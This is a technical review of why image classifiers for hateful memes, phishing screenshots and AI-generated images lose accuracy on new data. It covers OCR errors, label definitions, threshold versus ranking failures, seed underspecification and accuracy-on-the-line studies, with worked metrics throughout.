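In 2020, Facebook released a dataset for the Hateful Memes Challenge. Its makers made the memes by pairing captions with pictures, and the captions all used white Impact lettering with a black edge. They also supplied each caption as a text file, so competitors never had to extract the words from the image.

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) asked whether classifiers trained on these memes would work on real ones. They collected 2,840 images from Pinterest, including captioned pictures, plain text and screenshots of conversations. Such images come without a transcript, so a classifier that needs the words has to rely on text-recognition software (OCR).

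OCR programs were sensitive to layout. The researchers compared the programs' output with hand-typed text for 100 images from each dataset, using a similarity measure that is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. When they prepared the images to suit Facebook's lettering, EasyOCR scored 0.53 on Facebook memes and 0.30 on Pinterest memes. When they prepared them for a layout common on Pinterest, with text on a plain background outside the picture, it scored 0.67 on Pinterest memes and 0.32 on Facebook memes.

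To see how much OCR errors matter, Kirk and colleagues ran seven models on three sets of memes: Facebook memes with the supplied captions, the same memes with text from an OCR program, and Pinterest memes with OCR text. They reported F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that finds no hateful memes.

| Model | Input | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
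|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Image and text | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT | Image and text | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid | Image and text | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT | Text | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid | Image | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP, no training on memes | Image | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP features with a simple classifier | Image | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

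Late Fusion, which combines the outputs of an image model and a text model, lost 0.028 when OCR text replaced the supplied captions. The memes and labels were the same, so text extraction must have caused that loss. The model lost another 0.094 on the Pinterest memes for several reasons, including new subjects, new formats, different labels and probably more OCR errors, because Pinterest's layouts vary more.

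OCR accounts for all of Text BERT's decline. Its F1 fell by 0.088 on the Facebook memes with OCR text and stayed about the same on Pinterest. Kirk and colleagues write that all three models combining image and text did worse on Pinterest than on Facebook memes with OCR text, but their figures for MMBT-Grid show a small rise. With about 200 hateful memes in each set, a difference of 0.02 is too small to interpret.

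The three image-only models performed no worse. They don't use a transcript, so transcription errors couldn't affect them, and two of them use features from CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

These F1 values are hard to interpret, however, because they depend on how many memes a model flags. About 37% of the memes in each set were labelled hateful, so a program that flagged every meme would have an F1 of 0.54, higher than Late Fusion achieved even on Facebook's memes. A program that flagged 16% of the memes at random would have an F1 of about 0.22, and one that flagged 33% at random would have about 0.35. Image-Grid may therefore appear to improve on Pinterest only because it flagged more memes.

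The Pinterest labels are also noisy. Kirk and colleagues labelled each image according to the search that returned it. They counted an image as hateful if it came from a search for memes described as "sexist", "offensive" or "vulgar", or for certain slurs, and as harmless if it came from a search for words such as "funny", "cute" or "exercise". When they checked 50 images from each group by hand, 80% of those labelled hateful were hateful and 94% of those labelled harmless were harmless. If those rates hold for the whole sample, about 11% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect classifier would have an F1 of only about 0.84.

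The searches also changed the memes' subject matter. Pinterest blocked searches for "racist" memes, so the hateful images came largely from searches for sexist or vulgar ones, whereas "black people" and "white people" were among the most common phrases in Facebook's hateful memes. The keywords may also have made the two Pinterest classes easier to tell apart. A simple word-counting classifier was 68.2% accurate when trained and tested on Pinterest memes, but 60.7% accurate when trained and tested on Facebook memes. The experiment is good evidence that text extraction causes errors, but it can't be used to measure how many more unfamiliar content causes.

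### Memes from 4chan, with the text corrected by hand

A year later, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) removed OCR errors from the comparison in *Feels Bad Man*, a study of memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They trained UNITER, a type of model that had ranked near the top of Facebook's competition, on Facebook's memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan, 750 of them hateful. They had extracted the text with EasyOCR and corrected it by hand.

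UNITER's AUC on the 4chan memes was 0.56, only slightly better than chance. It detected 24% of the hateful memes, and 54% of the memes it flagged were hateful, compared with 43% of the whole test set. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because UNITER's scores barely separated hateful memes from the rest. A similar model trained on Facebook's memes had an AUC of 0.78 on Facebook's own test set.

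Models of the same kind did far better when the researchers trained them on 4chan memes. UNITER's AUC rose to 0.99 with 1,997 memes for training and 400 for testing. The 4chan memes evidently contained plenty of information that a model trained on Facebook's memes had not learned to use.

The AUC of 0.99 may be due as much to repetition as to the model's ability to recognize hate, though. Popular 4chan memes recur in many versions, and nearly half of the hateful memes that the best model caught were comic strips about a popular meme character. Versions of the same joke could easily have ended up in both the training and test sets. A model trained on these memes might do just as badly on memes from elsewhere.

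### Newer models and newer memes

Classifiers from 2026 still perform much worse on meme datasets they weren't trained on. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports a test of four classifiers trained on PrideMM, a set of 5,063 memes about LGBTQ+ subjects. On Facebook's constructed memes, their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.63. Three of the four also have published results on PrideMM's test set, where their AUC was between 0.81 and 0.84. All four use text as well as images, and the people targeted by the hate differ between the datasets, so any vocabulary a model had learned that was specific to one group would have helped it little on Facebook's memes.

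Vision-language models have broader training, but further training on one dataset can narrow them again. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, constructed 5,000 memes of 25 types. Two-thirds are hateful, for instance because they contain disguised slurs or pair a cheerful picture with clashing words. The rest are harmless and include replies that oppose hate. Models that did well on Facebook's memes after training on them performed almost randomly on the new ones. A small adjustment based on 500 of the new memes raised macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, by about 30 points to roughly 75 out of 100. As in the 4chan study, the models could process the new memes but had learned the wrong rule for them. Four researchers created all 5,000 memes and chose types they expected to be difficult, so the result doesn't predict accuracy on an ordinary collection.

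In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected 2,455 memes posted on 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo in early 2024 and tested vision-language models on them without further training. Given the image alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, but Google's newer Gemini-3 was right 67% of the time.

Gemini-3's errors varied greatly by platform. When it received both the meme and its post, it caught 755 of the 1,062 hateful memes from 4chan, but only 14 of the 132 from X and 21 of the 124 from Weibo. It rarely flagged a harmless meme on X and never did on Weibo. Hate on 4chan was full of explicit slurs, whereas on X it mostly appeared in arguments about politics and war, and on Weibo it tended to concern nations and current events.

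The higher accuracy figures are probably too high for a typical collection. The researchers selected the final set from 535,471 candidates. They accepted labels automatically when three models largely agreed, sent other cases to people, and dropped those that remained ambiguous. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also among the models tested, and it had the highest accuracy, 90%. The researchers also removed images with no text or more than about 100 characters, which would exclude most screenshots of conversations and articles.

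A source dataset may also lack some languages. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, taken from communities that speak those languages. Specialised classifiers trained on one language sometimes did well on a related one, such as Italian after training on Spanish, but did very poorly on distant ones. General vision-language models varied less across languages, but even the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a macro-F1 that ranged from 0.59 on Italian memes to 0.77 on Arabic ones when prompted in the meme's language.

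Some errors come from single words. Jennifer and colleagues noticed that their models tended to label memes containing the word "Jew" as hateful even when the context was harmless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists the same over-sensitivity to keywords among the faults of current vision-language models, along with a tendency to miss coded hate. A target collection with more news screenshots would probably produce more keyword errors, since articles about hate use many of the same words.

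### Screenshots of phishing pages

Phishing detectors provide a clearer test of unfamiliar content, because people usually disagree less about whether a page impersonates a company than about whether a meme is hateful. Many detectors use a reference list of brands. Phishpedia, for example, finds the logo in a screenshot and compares its features with those of the logos on the list. It flags the page as phishing if the similarity to a listed logo is at least 0.83 and the page's web address doesn't belong to that brand.

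In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested detectors of this kind on screenshots of 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. Their crawler captured the pages between July 2021 and July 2023 from addresses reported to an industry group. To make the comparison fair, they retrained the detectors with the same list of 277 brands, which included only 110 of the 270 imitated brands.

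Phishpedia caught 87.97% of the phishing pages that imitated brands on its list, but only 70.47% of all the phishing pages. These figures imply that it caught 31% of the 139,159 pages that imitated unlisted brands. It must have matched each of those it caught to some other brand on the list, either by mistake or because the page also displayed that brand's logo.

The table gives the same calculation for the six detectors that Ji and colleagues ran on the full collection with the updated reference lists. The last column shows how often a detector identified the right brand when it detected a page imitating a brand on its reference list.

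| Detector | What it compares | Recall, listed brands | Recall, unlisted brands | False positive rate | Right brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88% | 31% | 16% | 97% |
| Involution | Logos | 85% | 26% | 4% | 99.6% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, plus a check for login forms | 66% | 22% | 0% | 98% |
| PhishZoo | Listed logos with the whole screenshot | 86% | 86% | 94% | 33% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshots | 41% | 43% | 14% | 66% |
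| EMD | Whole screenshots | 31% | 28% | 26% | 23% |

PhishZoo has the highest recall on all pages, 86.28%, but its false positive rate is 93.92%, so it flags genuine pages even more often than phishing pages. A test that used only phishing pages would miss this and rank PhishZoo first. Two-thirds of its detections for listed brands name the wrong company. Ji and colleagues trace this to a crude method of matching logos with screenshots and to poorly chosen keywords, including common words such as "the" and "in".

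A detector can fail to recognize a known brand that has changed its logo. With its original reference list, Phishpedia caught 74.46% of the pages imitating listed brands. When Ji and colleagues added 103 newer or alternative logos to the 3,064 already on the list, recall rose to 87.97%. Recall on unlisted brands hardly changed, from 30.7% to 31.2%, as one would expect if the new logos only filled gaps in the coverage of listed brands. The researchers chose the additions after finding the list's shortcomings in a first evaluation, so routine updates might bring a smaller gain.

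Comparing whole screenshots avoids the dependence on logos but runs into the variety of page layouts. VisualPhishNet learns from groups of three screenshots: an anchor a, another page p from the same website and a page n from a different one. Training reduces the following quantity, where f gives an image's features:

max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 2.2, 0)

The triplet loss is zero once the squared distance from the anchor page to the page from a different website exceeds its squared distance to the page from the same website by at least 2.2. The detector flags any page whose features are close enough to those of a page from a listed brand, unless the web address is the brand's own. It can therefore leave a page unmatched, which the three-brand softmax classifier can't do. But the distances are only meaningful if the features separate new layouts as well as they separate those used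 in training.

In the original tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues, VisualPhishNet had an AUC of 0.988 and caught about 93% of phishing pages at a false positive rate of about 4%. It matched 81% of the phishing pages to the right website. In the evaluation by Ji and colleagues, it caught about 41% of phishing pages at a false positive rate of 14%. It caught and correctly identified only 27% of the pages imitating listed brands. The original phishing pages all came from one collection, with 40% used in training and the rest in testing, so the test pages probably resembled the training pages more than later phishing pages did.

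Some of the decline may come from the threshold. Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 phishing pages that VisualPhishNet had missed, and 83% of them had a distance between 1.0 and 1.5, not far above the threshold of 1.0. A higher threshold would have caught many of them but also flagged more genuine pages, and the published figures don't include how many more.

False positives and missed detections have similar causes. A detector will flag a genuine website outside the reference list if its logo or layout looks enough like a listed brand's, because its web address doesn't belong to that brand. PhishIntention avoided this by also requiring a form that asks for login details, but it caught fewer phishing pages than Phishpedia.

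The false positive rates are less certain than the recall figures. The 2,500 genuine pages came from 100 popular websites, each captured once a month for 25 months. If a site looked much the same throughout, a detector would make the same mistake up to 25 times, so Phishpedia's 406 false positives could come from as few as 17 sites. Only 14 of the 100 sites belonged to brands on the list.

The genuine pages also came from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, while a live crawler captured the phishing pages. Archived pages sometimes have missing pictures or broken layouts. These pages were used only for testing, so the detectors couldn't learn this difference as a shortcut. But these flaws may still have made the genuine pages easier or harder to match than live ones.

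The phishing pages aren't a random sample either. Ji and colleagues grouped similar screenshots, dropped groups of 20 or fewer, which removed rare designs, and took at most 1,000 from each remaining group. With the same reference list, Phishpedia's recall was 61% on the full collection and 57% on a smaller test with one page from each of the 4,190 groups. Common designs therefore seem somewhat easier for it, and its recall on rare ones could be lower still.

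### When labellers use different definitions

Some of the measured losses may come from concept shift, where the target collection's labellers used a different definition of the class, rather than from mistakes by the classifier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 memes are hateful under the source dataset's definition, and a classifier catches 160 of them, a recall of 80%. It also flags 10% of the other 800. If the target collection's labellers count another 150 memes as hateful because they insult politicians, and the classifier had already flagged 15 of those, its recall falls to 175 out of 350, or 50%, with the same images and predictions. Its precision rises from 67% to 73%.

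Definitions of hate vary widely. Facebook's covers attacks on protected groups, such as racial or religious groups. The Pinterest labels depend on whether users described a meme with words like "offensive" or "vulgar", and a vulgar joke may not attack any group. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes a narrower test, which requires a hateful meme to combine an assumption about who is good or bad with a false claim. The Spanish memes used by Wang and colleagues have a separate label for content that is inappropriate but not hate speech.

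Xing and colleagues define hate broadly, including political conflict and international relations. One of their examples is a meme that, by their own description, satirises Europe's dependence on the United States. Few people who apply Facebook's definition would call that hate speech. On X and Weibo, Gemini-3 had very few false positives and very low recall, as one would expect if it used a narrower definition than the labellers. Xing and colleagues attribute the pattern to excessive caution and to difficulty with languages other than English. All three explanations could be partly right, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

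A label can also depend on information outside the image. Xing and colleagues describe a meme that looks harmless alone but becomes hateful with its accompanying post. If someone saves the meme without the post, no image classifier can reliably recover that label. Supplying the post raised Gemini-3's accuracy from 67% to 73% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 90% to 86%.

Culture and translation can also change the meaning. Wang and colleagues discuss an Arabic meme about a couple's argument, whose caption literally translates as "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as a harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating". The English version combines the word "hate" with a protected group, and the model wrongly labelled it hateful.

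Researchers also differ on what counts as a screenshot. Kirk and colleagues put text-only memes in a separate category from screenshots, whereas Prasse and colleagues counted images of plain text as screenshots. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were plain text and 7% were screenshots. A classifier that followed the broader definition perfectly would flag both groups, but only about a third of those images would be screenshots under the narrower definition.

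## Why classifiers with similar test scores fail in different ways

SAFE and DIRE both did well on the original files in RRDataset, but sharing the files on social media severely lowered SAFE's score and barely changed DIRE's. Two classifiers can score similarly on the same images while relying on different features, and a change to the images may remove only the features that one of them uses.

### Many boundaries fit the same training images

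Suppose a detector of AI-generated images has only two features. The content feature is 1 if the picture itself shows signs of generation and −1 if it doesn't. The format feature is 1 if the file has no compression traces and −1 if it does. In the source dataset the two features always agree, as they almost always do in GenImage, so every generated image is at (1, 1) and every real one is at (−1, −1). Let the constant b and the threshold both be 0.

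Any two weights that add up to 2 give the generated training images a score of 2 and the real ones a score of −2. Classifiers with such weights therefore assign the same probabilities to these images, and all of them reach 100% accuracy on a held-out test. But a compressed screenshot of a generated picture sits at (1, −1), where the score is the first weight minus the second, so these classifiers can give it different labels.

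| Starting weights | Final weights (content, format) | Score of a generated training image | Score of the generated screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | −1 |

The detector with weights (2, 0) flags the screenshot with the same confidence as before. The detector with weights (1, 1) puts it exactly on the decision boundary, and the one with weights (0.5, 1.5) classifies it as real.

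The final weights depend on the starting weights. The two features are always equal in the training images, so each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. The table assumes that training stops once the generated images score 2. In a real network, software draws the starting weights at random, using a number called the seed.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the source. They separate this from cases where relying on a shortcut improves the test score. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the skin might not show, so a classifier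 that ignored it would have scored worse. Retraining with another seed should produce the same fault. In the two-feature example, by contrast, a detector that ignores the format scores just as well as one that relies on it, so different training runs can go wrong in different ways.

Many training procedures penalise large weights. Here the penalty would favour (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, but that preference comes from the penalty, not the images. Adding one generated training image at (1, −1), also with a target score of 2, would leave (2, 0) as the only solution.

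### What happens when researchers retrain the same model

D'Amour and colleagues begin with an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. Two pairs of values fitted the same early counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

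They then built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each predictor could use a different variant from each group with little effect on its accuracy. The predictors did about equally well on other British participants, but their results varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British participants would have been little better than choosing one at random for participants from other backgrounds.

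D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had an accuracy of 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. Thirty copies of BiT, a larger network with more pretraining, had an accuracy of 86.2%, give or take 0.09 points. Copies with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet still differed in how well they handled shifted images. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in medical imaging, language and health-record models, though they describe some of the evidence as subtle.

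Later studies of seeds are consistent with this. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Picard in which the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 models differed by only 0.5 points on ImageNet. Its own experiments measured the share of inputs for which software could prove that small changes would not alter the classification. That share differed by 83 points between the best and worst of ten seeds.

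The clearest recent case comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs that differed in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like those used in training. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that was best on the familiar recordings was the worst. Six runs are too few to show that the order tends to reverse, but they show that models with nearly equal scores on familiar data can differ widely on other data.

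### Three detectors on images that people found suspicious

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on a target collection much like the material fact-checkers face. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service for checking suspected deepfakes (images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered). Journalists and fact-checkers began using the service in April 2024, and the general public in September. Users uploaded files, pasted links to posts or tagged a bot on X. The researchers added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated.

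Removing duplicates and all images without a photorealistic face left 1,208 fake images and 767 real ones. The face requirement would exclude screenshots of plain text. An image counted as fake if AI had generated or altered any part of it, while a genuine photograph with added text or stickers counted as real.

Seven people labelled the collection. They searched for original sources and fact-checkers' articles, and looked for signs of AI generation such as merged fingers or waxy skin. They labelled an image fake if it had three or more such signs, and dropped any image they couldn't label as real or fake. When the team's leader rechecked 269 images, 9% of the labels differed, but every disagreement was about whether an image should count as unknown.

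The collection leans towards hard cases because people often submitted images they couldn't judge themselves, though dropping the unsettled images must have removed some of the hardest. An image that is hard for a person may also be easy for a detector that responds to pixel traces, so it isn't clear how much the selection lowered the scores.

Three openly available image detectors did badly:

| Detector | AUC, own test data | AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
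|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

UFD, a one-layer classifier that uses CLIP features, flagged nearly every image, while NPR missed 71% of the fakes. All three detectors flagged fake images only slightly more often than real ones, so they had lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. They differed mainly in whether their scores happened to fall above or below the threshold.

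Some of the usual measures hide this. UFD's F1 rose from 0.75 on its own test data to 0.77 on the new collection. But about 61% of the images in that collection were fake, so a program that flagged every image as fake would have an F1 of about 0.76.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned correlations that exist only in academic datasets. Format shortcuts are an obvious candidate. The class was also broader in Deepfake-Eval-2024, which includes photographs that AI has altered only in part, whereas DistilDIRE's own test images were either photographs or entirely generated. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

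#### Further training and commercial detectors

Next, the researchers trained the detectors further (fine-tuned them) on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The published results are inconsistent about how much this helped. NPR has an accuracy of 0.69 and an AUC of 0.73 in the main text's table, but 0.58 and 0.55 in the supplementary table. The text reports a best image accuracy of 0.63 and an average AUC gain of 4.5%. Both figures fit the supplementary table much better, so the 0.69 is probably a mistake.

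After fine-tuning, UFD flagged every test image as fake, so its accuracy of 0.63 is just the share of fakes in the test. Chandra and colleagues think there were too few images to retrain the larger networks, and 60% of the collection is only about 1,200 images.

Commercial detectors did much better. The researchers tried eight from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org and ran the best three on the whole image collection. In the main text, the best detector has an accuracy of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.90, but the supplement lists another with an accuracy of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.88. The third had an accuracy of 0.77 and an AUC of 0.89. All three rarely flagged real images, with a precision of at least 0.97, but they missed 21% to 36% of the fakes.

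Chandra and colleagues argue that a good detector should reach at least 90%, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items. That doesn't quite follow, because labellers can agree on a wrong answer. They could also look up where an image came from, which a detector that receives only pixels can't do.

Excluding UFD, which flagged every image, the fine-tuned detectors were on average 9% less accurate on images with text overlays, and their F1 was 10.5% lower. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 5% of the errors involved images with overlaid text. A collection of mostly screenshots would be a better test.

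### When the ranking fails and when only the threshold is wrong

The three commercial detectors ranked the images about equally well, with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.90, but their accuracy differed by nine points, mostly because different numbers of fakes scored above the threshold. A better threshold could catch the missed fakes without retraining, so this fault is much easier to fix than the near-chance AUCs of UFD, DistilDIRE and NPR.

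The two-feature example can produce both failures. If the detector with weights (0.5, 1.5) is run on a collection of only compressed screenshots, the format feature is always −1, so generated images score −1 and real ones score −2. Every generated image ranks above every real one, which gives an AUC of 1, but with a threshold of 0 the detector misses every generated image. Lowering the threshold to −1.5 would correct all the mistakes.

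If we add real photographs that someone saved as PNG screenshots and never uploaded, they sit at (−1, 1) and score 1. That is higher than the generated images, while the other real images still score −2, so no threshold can separate the classes any more. A format change that affects all images equally may do little more than shift the scores, but a mixture of formats makes the ranking worse. Real features vary much more than in this example, so the ranking will probably get somewhat worse in either case.

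One detector showed both patterns in a single study. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, swapped faces in photographs from three public datasets and tested six detectors on the results. Half of the test images were fakes. These are the results of the detector MAT for fakes made with the program SimSwap:

| Source of the photographs | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
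|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.988 | 86.8% |
| FairFace | 0.901 | 50.3% |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.490 | 50.0% |

MAT's accuracy on both FairFace and CelebA-HQ was no better than a coin toss, and its F1 scores suggest that it flagged nearly every image. But the scores it gave individual images still ranked those from FairFace well, while they were useless for ranking those from CelebA-HQ. Accuracy alone would not show that a different threshold could improve MAT's results on FairFace but not on CelebA-HQ.

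#### A hundred difficult images

Many more detectors appear in a small benchmark by Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), *VendorBench-100*. They chose 79 fake and 21 real images to cover difficult cases such as face swaps, stills from generated videos and photographs with small AI edits. Most of the images were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The researchers tested 36 detectors at a threshold of 0.5 and ranked them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the yes-or-no answers match the labels. It is 1 if every answer is right and 0 if the answers are unrelated to the labels. With TP and FP for correct and wrong "fake" answers, and TN and FN for correct and wrong "real" answers, the formula is:

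MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The commercial detector TruthScan caught 28 fakes, missed 51 and flagged none of the 21 real images. Its MCC is therefore 28 · 21 / √(28 · 79 · 21 · 72), or 0.32.

| Detector | Type | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.143 | 0.876 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.322 |
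| Hive | Commercial | 0.900 | 0.304 | 0 | 0.290 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 0.835 | 0.095 | 0.646 |
| DRCT | Open source | 0.866 | 0.354 | 0.095 | 0.230 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vision-language model | 0.791 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.322 |
| GLM-5.2 | Vision-language model | 0.470 | 0.899 | 1 | −0.152 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the images slightly better than Reality Defender did, but caught fewer than half as many fakes. TruthScan's AUC of 0.923 means that a fake outscored a real image in about 1,530 of the 1,659 possible pairs. Most of the fakes it missed therefore still scored as more suspicious than most of the real images. GLM-5.2, by contrast, failed at ranking. It flagged all 21 real images as fake but was still 71% accurate because most of the images were fake.

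Across all 36 detectors, AUC and MCC had a correlation of about 0.86, so the two usually agree. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that some detectors had a high AUC with a disappointing MCC, but none had the reverse. This is largely because AUC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative example, that a detector ranks in the right order. A detector with recall r and false positive rate f at some threshold must rank at least r(1 − f) of these pairs correctly, so good performance at one threshold guarantees a decent AUC.

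With 21 real images, the individual figures are rough. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate above 10%. The researchers also ran each detector only once.

#### Political deepfakes

The same split appears in images from social media. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images, mostly from X. The commercial tool Winston had an AUC of 0.857 but an accuracy of only 61.6%. Its published error rates imply that it missed 87 of 200 fakes and wrongly flagged 2 of 32 real images.

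Hive's classifier did well here, with an AUC of 0.945 and a recall of about 82%, compared with 0.900 and 30% in *VendorBench-100*. It ranked the *VendorBench-100* images only a little less accurately, but the same kind of threshold worked far less well on them. Hive may also have changed its model between the two tests.

Lin and colleagues also tested twelve academic detectors, all trained on one source dataset, AI-Face. Their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.75. The most accurate, F3Net, was right on 89.4% of the images. The published percentages for these detectors all fit a test set of 173 fake and 15 real images. If that was the test set, F3Net labeled every real image fake, and a program that labeled every image fake would have been more accurate, at 92%. With so few real images, chance could explain much of the difference in AUC.

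A better threshold is hard to find. As Lin and colleagues explain, people use a detector because they don't know which images are fake, so they have no correct answers to use in setting the threshold. Even a carefully chosen threshold can stop working well when new generators and file formats appear. People also disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable, and a newsroom may want a different balance from a platform that labels millions of posts.

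### When test accuracy does predict accuracy elsewhere

There is good evidence that test scores can help predict how classifiers perform on new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 by repeating the steps that produced the original test set. They took 10,000 new images from Flickr and asked paid workers to pick out those that showed a given class, following the original instructions as closely as they could.

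Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for typical classifiers, but their order hardly changed. The best one on the old test, PNASNet, went from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new one. AlexNet, from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0% and came 64th both times. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The newest and most heavily tuned classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the others, as the slope of 1.11 implies. If years of tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, these classifiers should have lost the most.

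How the images were selected mattered more. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who had picked each image as an example of its class, and made three test sets with different average shares. Accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test score when the average share was 0.73, 3.2 points below at 0.85, and 2.1 points above at 0.93. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets. A modest preference for clear examples therefore raised accuracy by 14 points, which is a reason for caution about any score from a collection of hard cases.

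They also offer a simple model of the straight line. Suppose that each classifier has a skill s, and that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. If σ is 1 for both tests and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, the model predicts that an accuracy of 82.9% will fall to about 72.5%, and one of 56.5% to about 42.5%. That is close to what happened to PNASNet and AlexNet. The model works because one number describes each classifier. The detectors in the two-feature example have the same skill on the source images but different weaknesses, and no single number could describe them.

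#### Which shifts follow the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple linear models to large networks. They converted each classifier's source and target accuracies with the inverse of Φ, which makes the lines straighter, and plotted one against the other. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10, which appears several times below, is a set of tiny images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

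| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes, mostly from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained classifiers | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, classifiers trained from scratch | 0.536 |
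| CIFAR-10 | Test images with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved classifiers along the line but not off it.

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy disappeared for Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The task is to recognise tumours, and the target images came from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Among classifiers with about 95% accuracy on the source, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs for each model didn't remove the spread, so random seeds can't be the whole cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

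Miller and colleagues also worked out mathematically when a line should appear. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift can stretch the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and it can add a displacement in a random direction. For a linear classifier whose weights don't depend on that direction,

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

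and the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given list of weights, so the displacement hardly changes the score. With α/γ = 0.7, every classifier that is 95% accurate on the source should be about 87.5% accurate on the target.

The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, for example by adding the same amount of noise in every direction to clouds that are long and thin. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

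Their model also suggests why results on screenshots could depart from the line. Compression and rescaling move images along features that respond to file history, not in a random direction, and classifiers with the same test accuracy may give those features very different weights. In the two-feature example, a change in format from 1 to −1 lowers the three scores by 0, 2 and 3.

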